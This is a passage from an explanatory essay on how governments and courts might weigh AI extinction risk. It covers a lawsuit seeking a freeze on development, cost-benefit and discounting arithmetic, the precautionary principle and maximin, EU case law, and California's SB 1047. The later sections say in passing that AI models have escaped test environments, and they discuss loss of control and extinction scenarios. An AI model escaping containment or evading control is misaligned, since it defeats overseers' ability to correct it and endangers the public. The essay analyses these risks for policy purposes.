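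The companies are likely to add that the California legislature has set rules on safety plans and incident reports but has not banned development. The nonprofits say the state's policy is to promote the safe development of frontier AI. Both sides can use that phrase, since it supports safety but also implies that development will continue. A law that requires companies to disclose a risk does not necessarily permit them to take it, but a judge may hesitate to impose a ban that legislators did not.

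Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial but the injunction is much harder to justify. He objects that the 63-page complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Aircraft and medicines are not perfectly predictable either, but governments allow them because people can measure and manage the risks. The comparison is fair, but it also helps the plaintiffs, who object that AI companies do not have to satisfy anyone the way an aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator before carrying passengers.

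An order against five companies would not bind developers in China or a new American rival. The companies can argue that it would let less careful competitors take the lead, and a judge could properly consider this when deciding whether a freeze would protect the public. The order could still be useful, because the five defendants are among the leading developers and it would remove each one's fear of falling behind the other four.

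AI companies could not agree among themselves to pause development without legal risk. According to Bot Mutiny, CBS News reported a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google made an illegal agreement to slow AI development. A company that wanted to slow down might therefore prefer to settle with a state and accept outside oversight under a court order. The judge would have to check that the terms were clear and lawful, but would not have to decide whether AI could kill everyone.

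## How do analysts weigh a small chance of extinction against the cost of preventing it?

A judge who froze AI development would impose a large and certain cost to prevent a harm that might never happen. Government agencies make smaller choices of this kind when they decide whether a safety rule justifies its cost. In the United States they usually use cost-benefit analysis, in which they put a money value on a measure's good and bad effects and compare the totals.

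Nobody knows in advance which outcomes will occur, so analysts use expected values. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million.

Analysts count deaths using the value of a statistical life, the sum a government uses to value a small reduction in many people's risk of death. The American judge Richard Posner explains the idea in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If someone would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, economists divide $70 by 0.00001 and get $7 million. They often estimate such amounts from the extra wages employers have to pay for dangerous work.

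Suppose a measure would lower the chance that everyone in the United States dies by one in 10,000. With 335 million people and $13 million per statistical life, the benefit is:

335,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $13,000,000 = about $436 billion

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Using that value raises the benefit to about $476 billion, and the measure passes a cost-benefit test if it costs less than that.

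We get the same answer if we suppose that each American would pay $1,420, which is one ten-thousandth of $14.2 million. A family of four would have to be willing to pay $5,680 for a reduction in risk that nobody could observe. Asking whether that sounds reasonable is probably a better test of the result than considering the total in billions of dollars.

### The death of everyone

Most studies of what people pay for safety concern risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and in all of them the rest of the world survives. In a review of Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), the law professor Jonathan Wiener (2005, *Book Reviews*) argued that multiplying the value of one life by the number of people alive leaves out the separate loss of humanity as a whole. He called the result a "serious underestimate of infinity", a phrase an economist had used about attempts to price all of nature's services.

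The objection is right about the price of extinction itself. Multiplying 335 million Americans by $14.2 million gives nearly $4.8 quadrillion, more than 150 times what the country produces in a year, and nobody could pay or receive such a sum. The objection is weaker against valuing a small change in risk. A worker who would pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying alone in an accident would presumably pay at least as much to avoid the same chance of dying along with their children. The official figure therefore seems usable as a lower limit that covers only people's interest in their own survival.

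### Posner's collider sum

In *Catastrophe*, Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle colliders, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside machines that might attack or enslave people because he thought they needed decades of further scientific progress. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of the book, describes Posner's calculations.

Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. He counted the six billion people then alive, added another six billion to represent future generations, and valued each life at only $50,000. He chose this low value because people seem to pay almost nothing to avoid extremely unlikely dangers. Parson found none of his arguments for it persuasive. Wiener noted that Posner knew economic theory did not support the value, and that he used it to show that his case for prevention held up even when lives counted for very little.

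For the collider, Posner assumed benefits of $250 million a year over ten years and a cost of $1.7 billion, for a net gain of about $400 million in present value (what future sums are worth today). He then assumed a one-in-10-million chance each year that the machine would destroy the Earth. One ten-millionth of $600 trillion is $60 million, so the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the collider's life at a 3% discount rate. Subtracting this from the $400 million gain leaves a net loss of $100 million.

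The table repeats the calculation with other probabilities that Parson cites, which the physicists offered as upper limits. The last column values the six billion people alive at $7 million each, a total that Wiener calculates as $42 quadrillion.

| Chance of destroying the Earth, per year | Net value if extinction costs $600 trillion | Net value if extinction costs $42 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
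| 1 in 500,000 (Brookhaven, the collider's own laboratory) | −$10 billion | −$700 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | −$100 million | −$35 billion |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN) | +$390 million | −$300 million |
| 1 in 500 billion (Brookhaven's most reassuring case) | +$400 million | +$400 million |

An analyst could defend any of these rows, so a government cannot use the method to decide whether to run the collider. The benefits are just as uncertain. Posner called his own estimate of them a "wild guess", and if they were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would barely cover its costs even without any danger. Parson concludes that officials would probably decide on other grounds, such as how much they value scientific ambition over restraint, and produce the figures afterwards. That may be too harsh, since the calculation at least shows what a physicist would have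 to establish to defend the collider on these terms. The annual chance of disaster must be below about one in 13 million if extinction costs $600 trillion, and below about one in 900 million if it costs $42 quadrillion.

### The probability implied by present spending

Posner also ran the calculation backwards, a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. Expected cost equals probability times loss, so dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause gives the probability at which that spending would make sense. If the real probability is much higher, the government is probably spending too little.

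NASA was spending about $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids. Dividing that by $600 trillion, the assumed loss from extinction, implies that an extinction-level impact has a yearly chance of roughly one in 100 million, which is close to scientists' estimates. But a two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people. Posner valued each life at $2 million for this likelier event, making the loss $3 quadrillion. The implied probability then falls to about one in 800 million, far below the estimated one in 250,000 or so. On these figures the government was neglecting medium-sized asteroids, a conclusion Parson accepts.

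The method worked less well for climate change. Posner compared $1.7 billion of annual spending with a loss of $66.6 trillion from abrupt warming and reported an implied probability of one in 388,000, but Parson pointed out that the correct figure is about one in 39,000. Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained that Posner had also left out spending on energy technology. After correcting for the omitted spending and for the delay before any catastrophe, Parson got about one in 10,000, which was within the range of expert estimates and so removed most of the evidence that governments were spending too little.

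If the US government spent $1 billion a year on preventing extinction by AI, and counted only American lives at the current official value, the same division would give an implied probability of about one in 4.8 million a year. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were among the less worried groups, gave a median estimate of 0.38% by 2100, or roughly one in 20,000 a year, so $1 billion looks very small even on their view.

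A larger budget would not necessarily help. Parson's main criticism is that Posner compares total spending with total risk instead of asking how much safety the next dollar buys. If no available measure would reduce a danger, nothing should be spent on it, however likely it is. A small budget may be enough if a cheap measure would remove the danger.

### Prevention for people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from specific measures and argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

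They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They put the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, taking most of these figures from Ord. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

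Their proposed measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
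2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and a dollar loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Counting only the benefits to them, worth $517 billion, the package still passes a cost-benefit test. Under assumptions the analysts consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

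The argument depends mostly on the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Many readers will agree, but nobody can check the estimate by observation. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so if it achieved only a tenth of the assumed reduction, its costs would far exceed its benefits.

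The parts of the package also have very different support. Most of the money goes on pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley show that ordinary pandemics alone would justify this spending. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. This argument is strong because pandemics of this size have happened before, but it does not support the AI measures, which make up at most $10 billion of the total. The AI measures are cheap, however, and on the cautious figures, $10 billion of AI safety work pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

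Posner suggests several reasons why governments have not acted on the case for prevention. A disaster with a 1% annual probability has less than a 10% chance of happening within ten years, so most politicians will have left office before anyone can blame them. Officials ignore risks below a certain size because they have too much else to do, and small countries hope that large ones will pay. Shulman and Thornley add that a campaigner for prevention personally bears much of the burden but gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

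Some philosophers, known as longtermists, would go much further, because they think it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley reply that this argument "overshoots" because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would remove a government that tried this. They do accept that a government can count what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of the distant future. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually for refuges.

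They also think the extra longtermist spending would achieve little, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point. After that, early detection that halves the second chance cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

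Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes at once, because the projects to prevent them compete for the same money. If people would give up 30% of their income to prevent any one of four disasters, each project might pass on its own, but nobody can give up 120% of their income to prevent all four. This problem is minor for a $10 billion research programme but serious for a measure that would slow the whole economy.

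### Discounting and people not yet born

Analysts reduce the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. The table shows how the $476 billion benefit from the first example shrinks if the prevented deaths would have occurred later, with the population and the value of a life held constant.

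| When the deaths would occur | Value today at 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $390 billion | $354 billion | $242 billion |
| In 50 years | $177 billion | $109 billion | $16 billion |
| In 100 years | $66 billion | $25 billion | $0.5 billion |

At an annual discount rate of 7%, one death today outweighs 750,000 deaths in 200 years. This is hard to defend when applied to people's lives. An investor's dollar can grow over two centuries, but a person who dies in 2226 loses as much as one who dies now, and being impatient for one's own holiday is no reason to care less about someone else's life. Defenders of discounting can answer that a government that did not discount would have to sacrifice almost everything for the future, because so many more people will live then.

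Choosing a discount rate doesn't settle how to count the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. The official value of a statistical life is based on what living people pay to protect themselves, so it excludes the unborn. Posner doubled the death toll to account for them, but as Wiener notes, that number was arbitrary. Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never existing would add no one to the toll, while a longtermist might add trillions.

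The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the discount rates that American agencies use to analyze regulations, in guidance called Circular A-4. *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced a version that had stood for twenty years. The old version told agencies to use both 3% and 7%. The new one set a default of 2%, with lower rates for effects more than 30 years away. It also gave analysts more room to count people's aversion to large losses. This matters for catastrophes because plain expected value treats a 1% chance of losing everything as no worse than a certain loss of 1%.

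The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an order directing OMB to revoke it, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB did so in February and reinstated the 2003 version. In April its director, Russell Vought, also replaced the separate guidance on federal spending. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 text, which has a standard discount rate of 7%.

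An agency can still consider catastrophes under the older rules. The 2003 circular lets it add a calculation at a lower discount rate when a regulation would affect later generations. Where an agency cannot estimate a benefit, the circular recommends calculating how large the benefit must be for the rule to break even, a method that suits extinction risk fairly well. The return to higher discount rates most reduces the estimated benefit of measures against distant dangers. For a disaster within ten years, which some AI researchers fear, even the move from 2% to 7% reduces the benefit by less than half.

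### When the worst cases take over the sum

Cost-benefit analysts normally assume that extreme outcomes are too rare to dominate the total. Weitzman (2009), writing about climate change, showed that such outcomes may dominate it completely when the probability of catastrophe is "tiny but highly unknown".

A simplified model shows how an unlikely disaster can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose a disaster might halve everyone's consumption once, twice, three times, and so on without end. Each further halving is half as likely as the one before but does twice as much harm, so each adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total is infinite. It remains infinite even if the disaster has only a one-in-a-million chance of starting. If each halving were a quarter as likely as the one before, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite.

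A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of an outcome falls slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we have little data, because we cannot rule out that the world is far more variable than it has looked. He also assumed that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that people should be willing to give up almost everything they have to avoid the risk.

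The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under these special conditions. People do not behave as if any outcome were infinitely bad. They cross roads and take jobs on building sites, and societies spend modest sums on protection against asteroids. If the harm has a limit, the total is finite. Weitzman accepted that an analyst has to set a limit and suggested deriving it from something like the value of a statistical life, but the answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen.

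Nordhaus seems right about extinction, at least for people alive today, because each person has only one life to lose and official practice puts a finite value on it. But a weaker form of Weitzman's warning still holds. An analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes because nobody knows their probability may be leaving out most of the expected loss.

If analysts count future generations, tiny probabilities can again dominate the calculation. If 10 quadrillion people might otherwise live, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth an expected 10,000 lives, and anyone can invent a scenario with that probability. Wiener observes that the number of imaginable catastrophes grows without limit as analysts accept lower probabilities. Prevention can also create remote dangers. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into pieces that are more likely to hit Earth, and a pause in AI might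 let a less careful country take the lead.

Analysts cannot use arithmetic to decide which of these scenarios to include in the calculation. They first need some test of evidence, perhaps like the German court's demand for a coherent account of how the harm would occur. Such a test might exclude a real danger, which is the mistake Posner wanted to correct. I still expect most governments to prefer that mistake to considering an endless list of scenarios.

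### Growth against extinction

The cost of restraining AI includes everything people would have gained from it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs those gains against the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction in each year that people use it. Society chooses when to stop using AI, which ends both the growth and the risk.

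Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing it is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain in consumption, so society continues developing the technology. As people grow richer, however, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

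How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a setting of 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they are rich or poor, while at higher settings it adds less for a rich person than for a poor one.

| Risk aversion | Years before stopping | Consumption by then | Total chance of extinction |
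|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Economists commonly use all three settings, and the acceptable risk ranges from one in 50 to one in three depending on which they choose. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to stop it. The decision is also less clear-cut in practice than in the model, because nobody knows the annual risk and a government may not be able to stop AI when it wants to.

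The result changes again if AI saves lives. Extra years of life hold their value better than extra consumption, which matters less to people who already have plenty. Jones therefore finds that even cautious people would accept much larger risks for a big enough fall in mortality. Counting only people alive today then stops favouring caution, because someone with a few years left and no interest in later generations might gamble on a cure for ageing at odds a longtermist would reject.

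Delaying AI differs from giving it up because the cures could still arrive later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or just under 0.4% of the world's population. An analyst who counts every life equally and ignores future generations would therefore favor the delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in twenty, a reduction of about 0.04 points would be enough.

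## When should precaution replace the weighing of costs and benefits?

Whether delaying AI by a year would be worth the lives lost to the delay depends on how much it would lower the risk of extinction, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), American rule-making has relied on cost-benefit analysis since 1981, but the method suits harms whose probability analysts can state with reasonable confidence. When analysts can list the possible outcomes but cannot defend a probability for each, they face deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Farber gives runaway AI as an example in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022).

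Decision theorists have no agreed method for catastrophes of this kind. Many governments turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm.

### Who has to prove what

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, treats this as a weak form of the precautionary principle and finds it sensible. Under it, a company cannot defeat a rule just by pointing to gaps in the evidence, but the regulator still has to show that the rule is worth having.

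Scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and wanted whoever proposes a risky activity to bear the burden of proof. Sunstein (2003) sums up this strong form of precaution as "better safe than sorry".

| Form | Rule | Burden of proof | Possible rule for a new AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Doubt about a harm is no excuse for doing nothing | The regulator must justify the measure | The regulator may require tests before it is sure that the model is dangerous |
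| Moderate | A credible threat of serious harm justifies a measure | The regulator must show that the threat is credible, and the developer must then show that the measure is unnecessary | After a model escapes its test environment, the regulator may suspend its use until the developer shows that it has fixed the problem |
| Strong | Nobody may go ahead until the activity is shown to be safe | The developer must prove safety | Nobody may train the model without proof that it will stay under control |

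Governments already apply something like the strong form to new medicines, which a company may not sell until it has shown that they are safe and effective. This works because companies can run clinical trials, and some medicines pass. As with the order that the eight states want against OpenAI, there is no such test for an AI developer to pass, so the same rule would currently amount to a ban.

### How the strong form forbids everything

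Sunstein objects that no option satisfies the strong form of the precautionary principle. If officials keep a medicine off the market until they are sure it is safe, patients it would have cured may die. The delay is a risk that nobody has shown to be acceptable, so the principle forbids it too. In his view, the strong form seems to give clear advice only because people notice the dangers of a new technology and overlook the dangers of doing without it.

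Supporters of the strong form could avoid the contradiction by applying it only to new activities, but they would then need a reason to favour the status quo. For extinction there is a fairly good one, because humanity has survived its whole history without superintelligence and has no experience of surviving with it. That reason is weaker if other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, are growing and AI could help against them.

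### Sunstein's exception for catastrophe

Sunstein thinks his objection still allows special treatment for the worst dangers. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes two narrower principles. If a harm cannot be undone and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep open the option of preventing it later. If an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

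Guarding against the worst case can lead to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls used this rule in his theory of justice, but thought it suited only unusual situations, in which the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options.

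The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions. He imagines a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a gunshot, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should choose B, since the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. If A were almost certain to bring the $100, it might be the better choice.

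Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) concludes that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is generally a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to leave people worse off. It lists four conditions under which maximin is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is so bad, or so bad and so likely, that an ordinary expected-value calculation could justify eliminating it. A third is a fat-tailed distribution of the kind that worried Weitzman. Only the fourth, deep uncertainty, clearly calls for something other than a better calculation.

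Sunstein argues in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) gives a more exact test. Under deep uncertainty, maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, neither offers hugely greater gains, and the cautious option does not itself cause extremely large losses.

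### What waiting is worth

Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm borrows from finance, where an investor can pay a small sum now for the right to decide later. AI developers face a similar choice when they consider publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer who keeps the weights private for a year can still publish them afterwards, but cannot take them back once other people have copied them.

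Suppose that publication would bring $100 billion in benefits if the model is safe and a $1 trillion loss if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 5%. The expected value of publishing now is:

0.95 × $100 billion − 0.05 × $1,000 billion = $45 billion

Waiting a year would reduce the benefits to $90 billion. If tests during that year were certain to reveal any danger, the developer would publish only a safe model, and the expected value would be 0.95 × $90 billion, or $85.5 billion. The option to wait would therefore be worth $40.5 billion. But if the tests could not reveal danger, the developer would publish anyway, and the delay would have lowered the expected value by $9.5 billion, to $35.5 billion. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the tests caught at least about one dangerous model in five.

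A pause in AI development has little option value unless somebody uses the time to learn something. Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes officials want to wait often prevents them from working out what would be lost by waiting. Pausing and continuing may both be partly irreversible. A government can lift a pause, but it cannot bring back people who died waiting for a cure, and it may not recover a lead that another country has taken.

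### Restrict or proceed?

The table shows how expected value and maximin can lead to different decisions. The units and probabilities are invented. Each outcome column describes what would happen if nobody restricted advanced AI, and the zero means that a restriction prevents the catastrophe.

| Policy | AI stays under control (90%) | Serious accident (9.9%) | Global catastrophe (0.1%) | Expected value | Worst outcome |
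|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −50 | −10,000 | 75 | −10,000 |
| Restrict | 20 | 10 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

An official who wants the highest expected value would proceed, while one who follows maximin would restrict AI to avoid the loss of 10,000. If the chance of catastrophe rose to 1% and the chance of a serious accident fell to 9%, the expected value of proceeding would drop to −14.5 and both officials would restrict AI. With these payoffs, the two policies have the same expected value when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.66%, so the first official would proceed using the superforecasters' median of 0.38% from the 2022 tournament and restrict AI using the AI experts' 3%. The second would restrict AI even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, because maximin doesn't use probabilities.

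Now suppose that restriction could also lead to catastrophe. A rival country builds a less careful system that causes the disaster anyway, and the country that held back has no comparable AI to defend itself with. If that outcome is worth −12,000 instead of 0, the expected value of restriction falls from 19 to 7 and its worst outcome becomes worse than that of proceeding, so both officials would now proceed. A deadly pandemic that unrestricted AI would have helped to stop could change the table in the same way.

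If the worst outcome of both policies is extinction, maximin ranks the two policies equally. The official would then have to ask which policy makes extinction more likely, a question maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Anyone who uses maximin to defend restriction must therefore also argue that restriction could not realistically lead to an equally bad outcome.

### Is AI a case of deep uncertainty?

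Sunstein suggests that nobody has a basis for saying whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, yet they oppose restrictions on AI development. People who agree that the uncertainty is deep can therefore still disagree about whether it strengthens or weakens the case for restrictions.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that deep uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices imply probabilities even when people don't state them. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars, strangers and mysterious noises. Those choices show what the dogs expect, but nobody would base policy on a dog's expectations.

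Sunstein concedes that pure deep uncertainty is rare. Regulators more often know that a probability lies within some range, such as 1% to 5%, but not where in that range. If a measure is worth its cost at every point in the range, regulators can adopt it without choosing a number. Sunstein gives the example of a technology that costs $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake because even the lowest estimate of the benefits exceeds the cost.

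For AI, this probably means officials can justify inexpensive measures, such as safety research and incident reports, without maximin. They would need maximin to justify a measure such as a halt to AI development, which might be worth its cost if the risk is 3% but not if it is 0.38%. But a halt is the measure least likely to satisfy Rawls's condition that people care little about what they give up. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

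*Maximin* adds that new technologies may offer "miracles", uncertain chances of an extraordinarily good result, the opposite of worst cases. Rowell treats best-case scenarios as a subject that regulators should consider in its own right. Such scenarios are a stronger reason against giving up AI permanently than against a pause, which would only delay the benefits.

Maximin also has the budget problem that Martin and Pindyck describe. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for lesser dangers that are up to 90% likely.

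He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples and adds that if we take too many precautions, "so be it". That is rather casual after several pages on the cost of precautions. He also does not say whether "strong" measures would include a halt.

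Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that scientific uncertainty about AI's threat to humanity calls for precaution, and that opponents of regulation use the same uncertainty as a reason to ignore the threat. They also think that international law requires states to act. The opponents they cite include John McGinnis, who wrote a chapter called *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, and Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, who listed ten ways the precautionary principle undermines progress in AI.

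*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that risk-management methods derived from the precautionary principle suited older "big data" systems but do not suit models such as ChatGPT. It prefers rules for particular applications. Such rules could work well for a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but not for a model that escapes before it has any application.

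### How plausible must the catastrophe be?

Maximin ignores probabilities, so it gives no grounds for dismissing invented disasters. Gardiner therefore considers only threats that are in some sense "realistic". Sunstein finds this puzzling because an official who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. But that judgement can be much rougher than a percentage. We can reject the idea that a pencil will destroy the world without deciding whether the chance is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion.

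Precaution is meant for cases where probabilities can't be estimated with confidence, but a numerical threshold for AI would require such estimates. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty with proposals to protect any AI system that has a significant probability of being sentient. Nobody can apply such a rule with confidence unless they can tell which side of the threshold a system falls on. Extinction researchers would have the same trouble with a rule that required precautions when the probability of extinction exceeded 1%.

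City Journal, reviewing Sunstein's 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, complains that leaders most need guidance when the real risks are unknowable. It adds that his advice to consider the size of a disaster, and its effects on those least able to recover, only adds uncertainty. The complaint is partly right, but officials can often judge how bad an outcome would be even if they cannot judge how likely it is.

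A threshold based on evidence is easier to use. An official could require a mechanism that experts have examined, some evidence that its early steps can happen, and an explanation of what would have to be true for the later steps to follow. Loss of control over an AI system would probably meet this test, since models have already broken out of test environments. Whether extinction would meet it is less clear, because the evidence for the last steps consists mostly of scenarios.

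A low threshold of evidence for precaution burdens developers and deprives people of AI's benefits, while a high one leaves the public exposed to risk. Scientists can say whether the evidence meets the threshold, but elected officials should presumably set it before a particular company's product is at stake.

### What European courts require

European Union law generally combines precaution with a weighing of costs and benefits. The EU treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it, and the courts also apply it to public health and safety. In guidance published in 2000, the European Commission said that officials should begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. It also said that any measures should be proportionate, be based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and remain open to review as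 the science develops.

The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make animals grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998 because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people, even though its own scientific committee had not found an immediate danger to public health. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued, but the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002.

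The judges held that officials may act before scientists have fully demonstrated a risk, but not on "mere conjecture". The available scientific data must adequately support the fear. Experts assess the danger, and political institutions decide how much of it society should accept. The judges also allowed officials to depart from their scientific committee's advice if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard, because experts have scientific but not democratic legitimacy.

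Two pesticide rulings on the same day in May 2018 show that precaution under EU law does not replace the weighing of costs and benefits. The EU's General Court upheld restrictions on three neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees, even though the science was uncertain. It struck down most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed what they would cost compared with doing nothing.

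Legislators can also require stronger evidence of risk than the general precautionary principle does. Italy imposed an emergency ban on a genetically modified maize in 2013, although the EU's food safety authority had found no new evidence of danger. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that precaution alone could not justify such a ban, because the EU law on modified food required an evident and serious risk.

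A European regulator who wanted to suspend a dangerous AI model could probably satisfy the virginiamycin test by citing documented escapes and the serious harm a similar escape might cause. A regulator who cited only the risk of extinction would have more trouble, because a court might call the last steps of the argument conjecture. The size of the feared harm could justify a stricter measure, but the regulator would still have to compare that measure with alternatives such as better containment or outside supervision.

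The political mood may also affect how much risk European institutions accept. Maior, writing as the first parts of the EU's AI Act took effect in February 2025, expected the European approach to move from treating risks as absolute towards emphasising AI's benefits. Under the reasoning in the Pfizer case, the institutions may make that choice, provided they first have a proper scientific account of the risk.

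## What evidence do lawmakers require before they regulate for catastrophe?

American legislators do not have to meet a test like the one in the Pfizer case, but the people who must sign or obey a law may demand more evidence than the legislators did. California has had the fullest debate about how much evidence is enough, because many of the leading AI developers are based there.

### The veto of SB 1047

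SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, reached California's governor in September 2024. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), it would have applied to companies that spent more than $100 million training a large model or $10 million fine-tuning one (adapting an existing model with further training). These companies would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

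Wiener told the Californian broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to cause these harms, and that the question was whether AI would make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous". OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to the governor that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Wiener and Lofgren could both have been right, because people can try to cause a disaster before anyone has shown that AI would help them.

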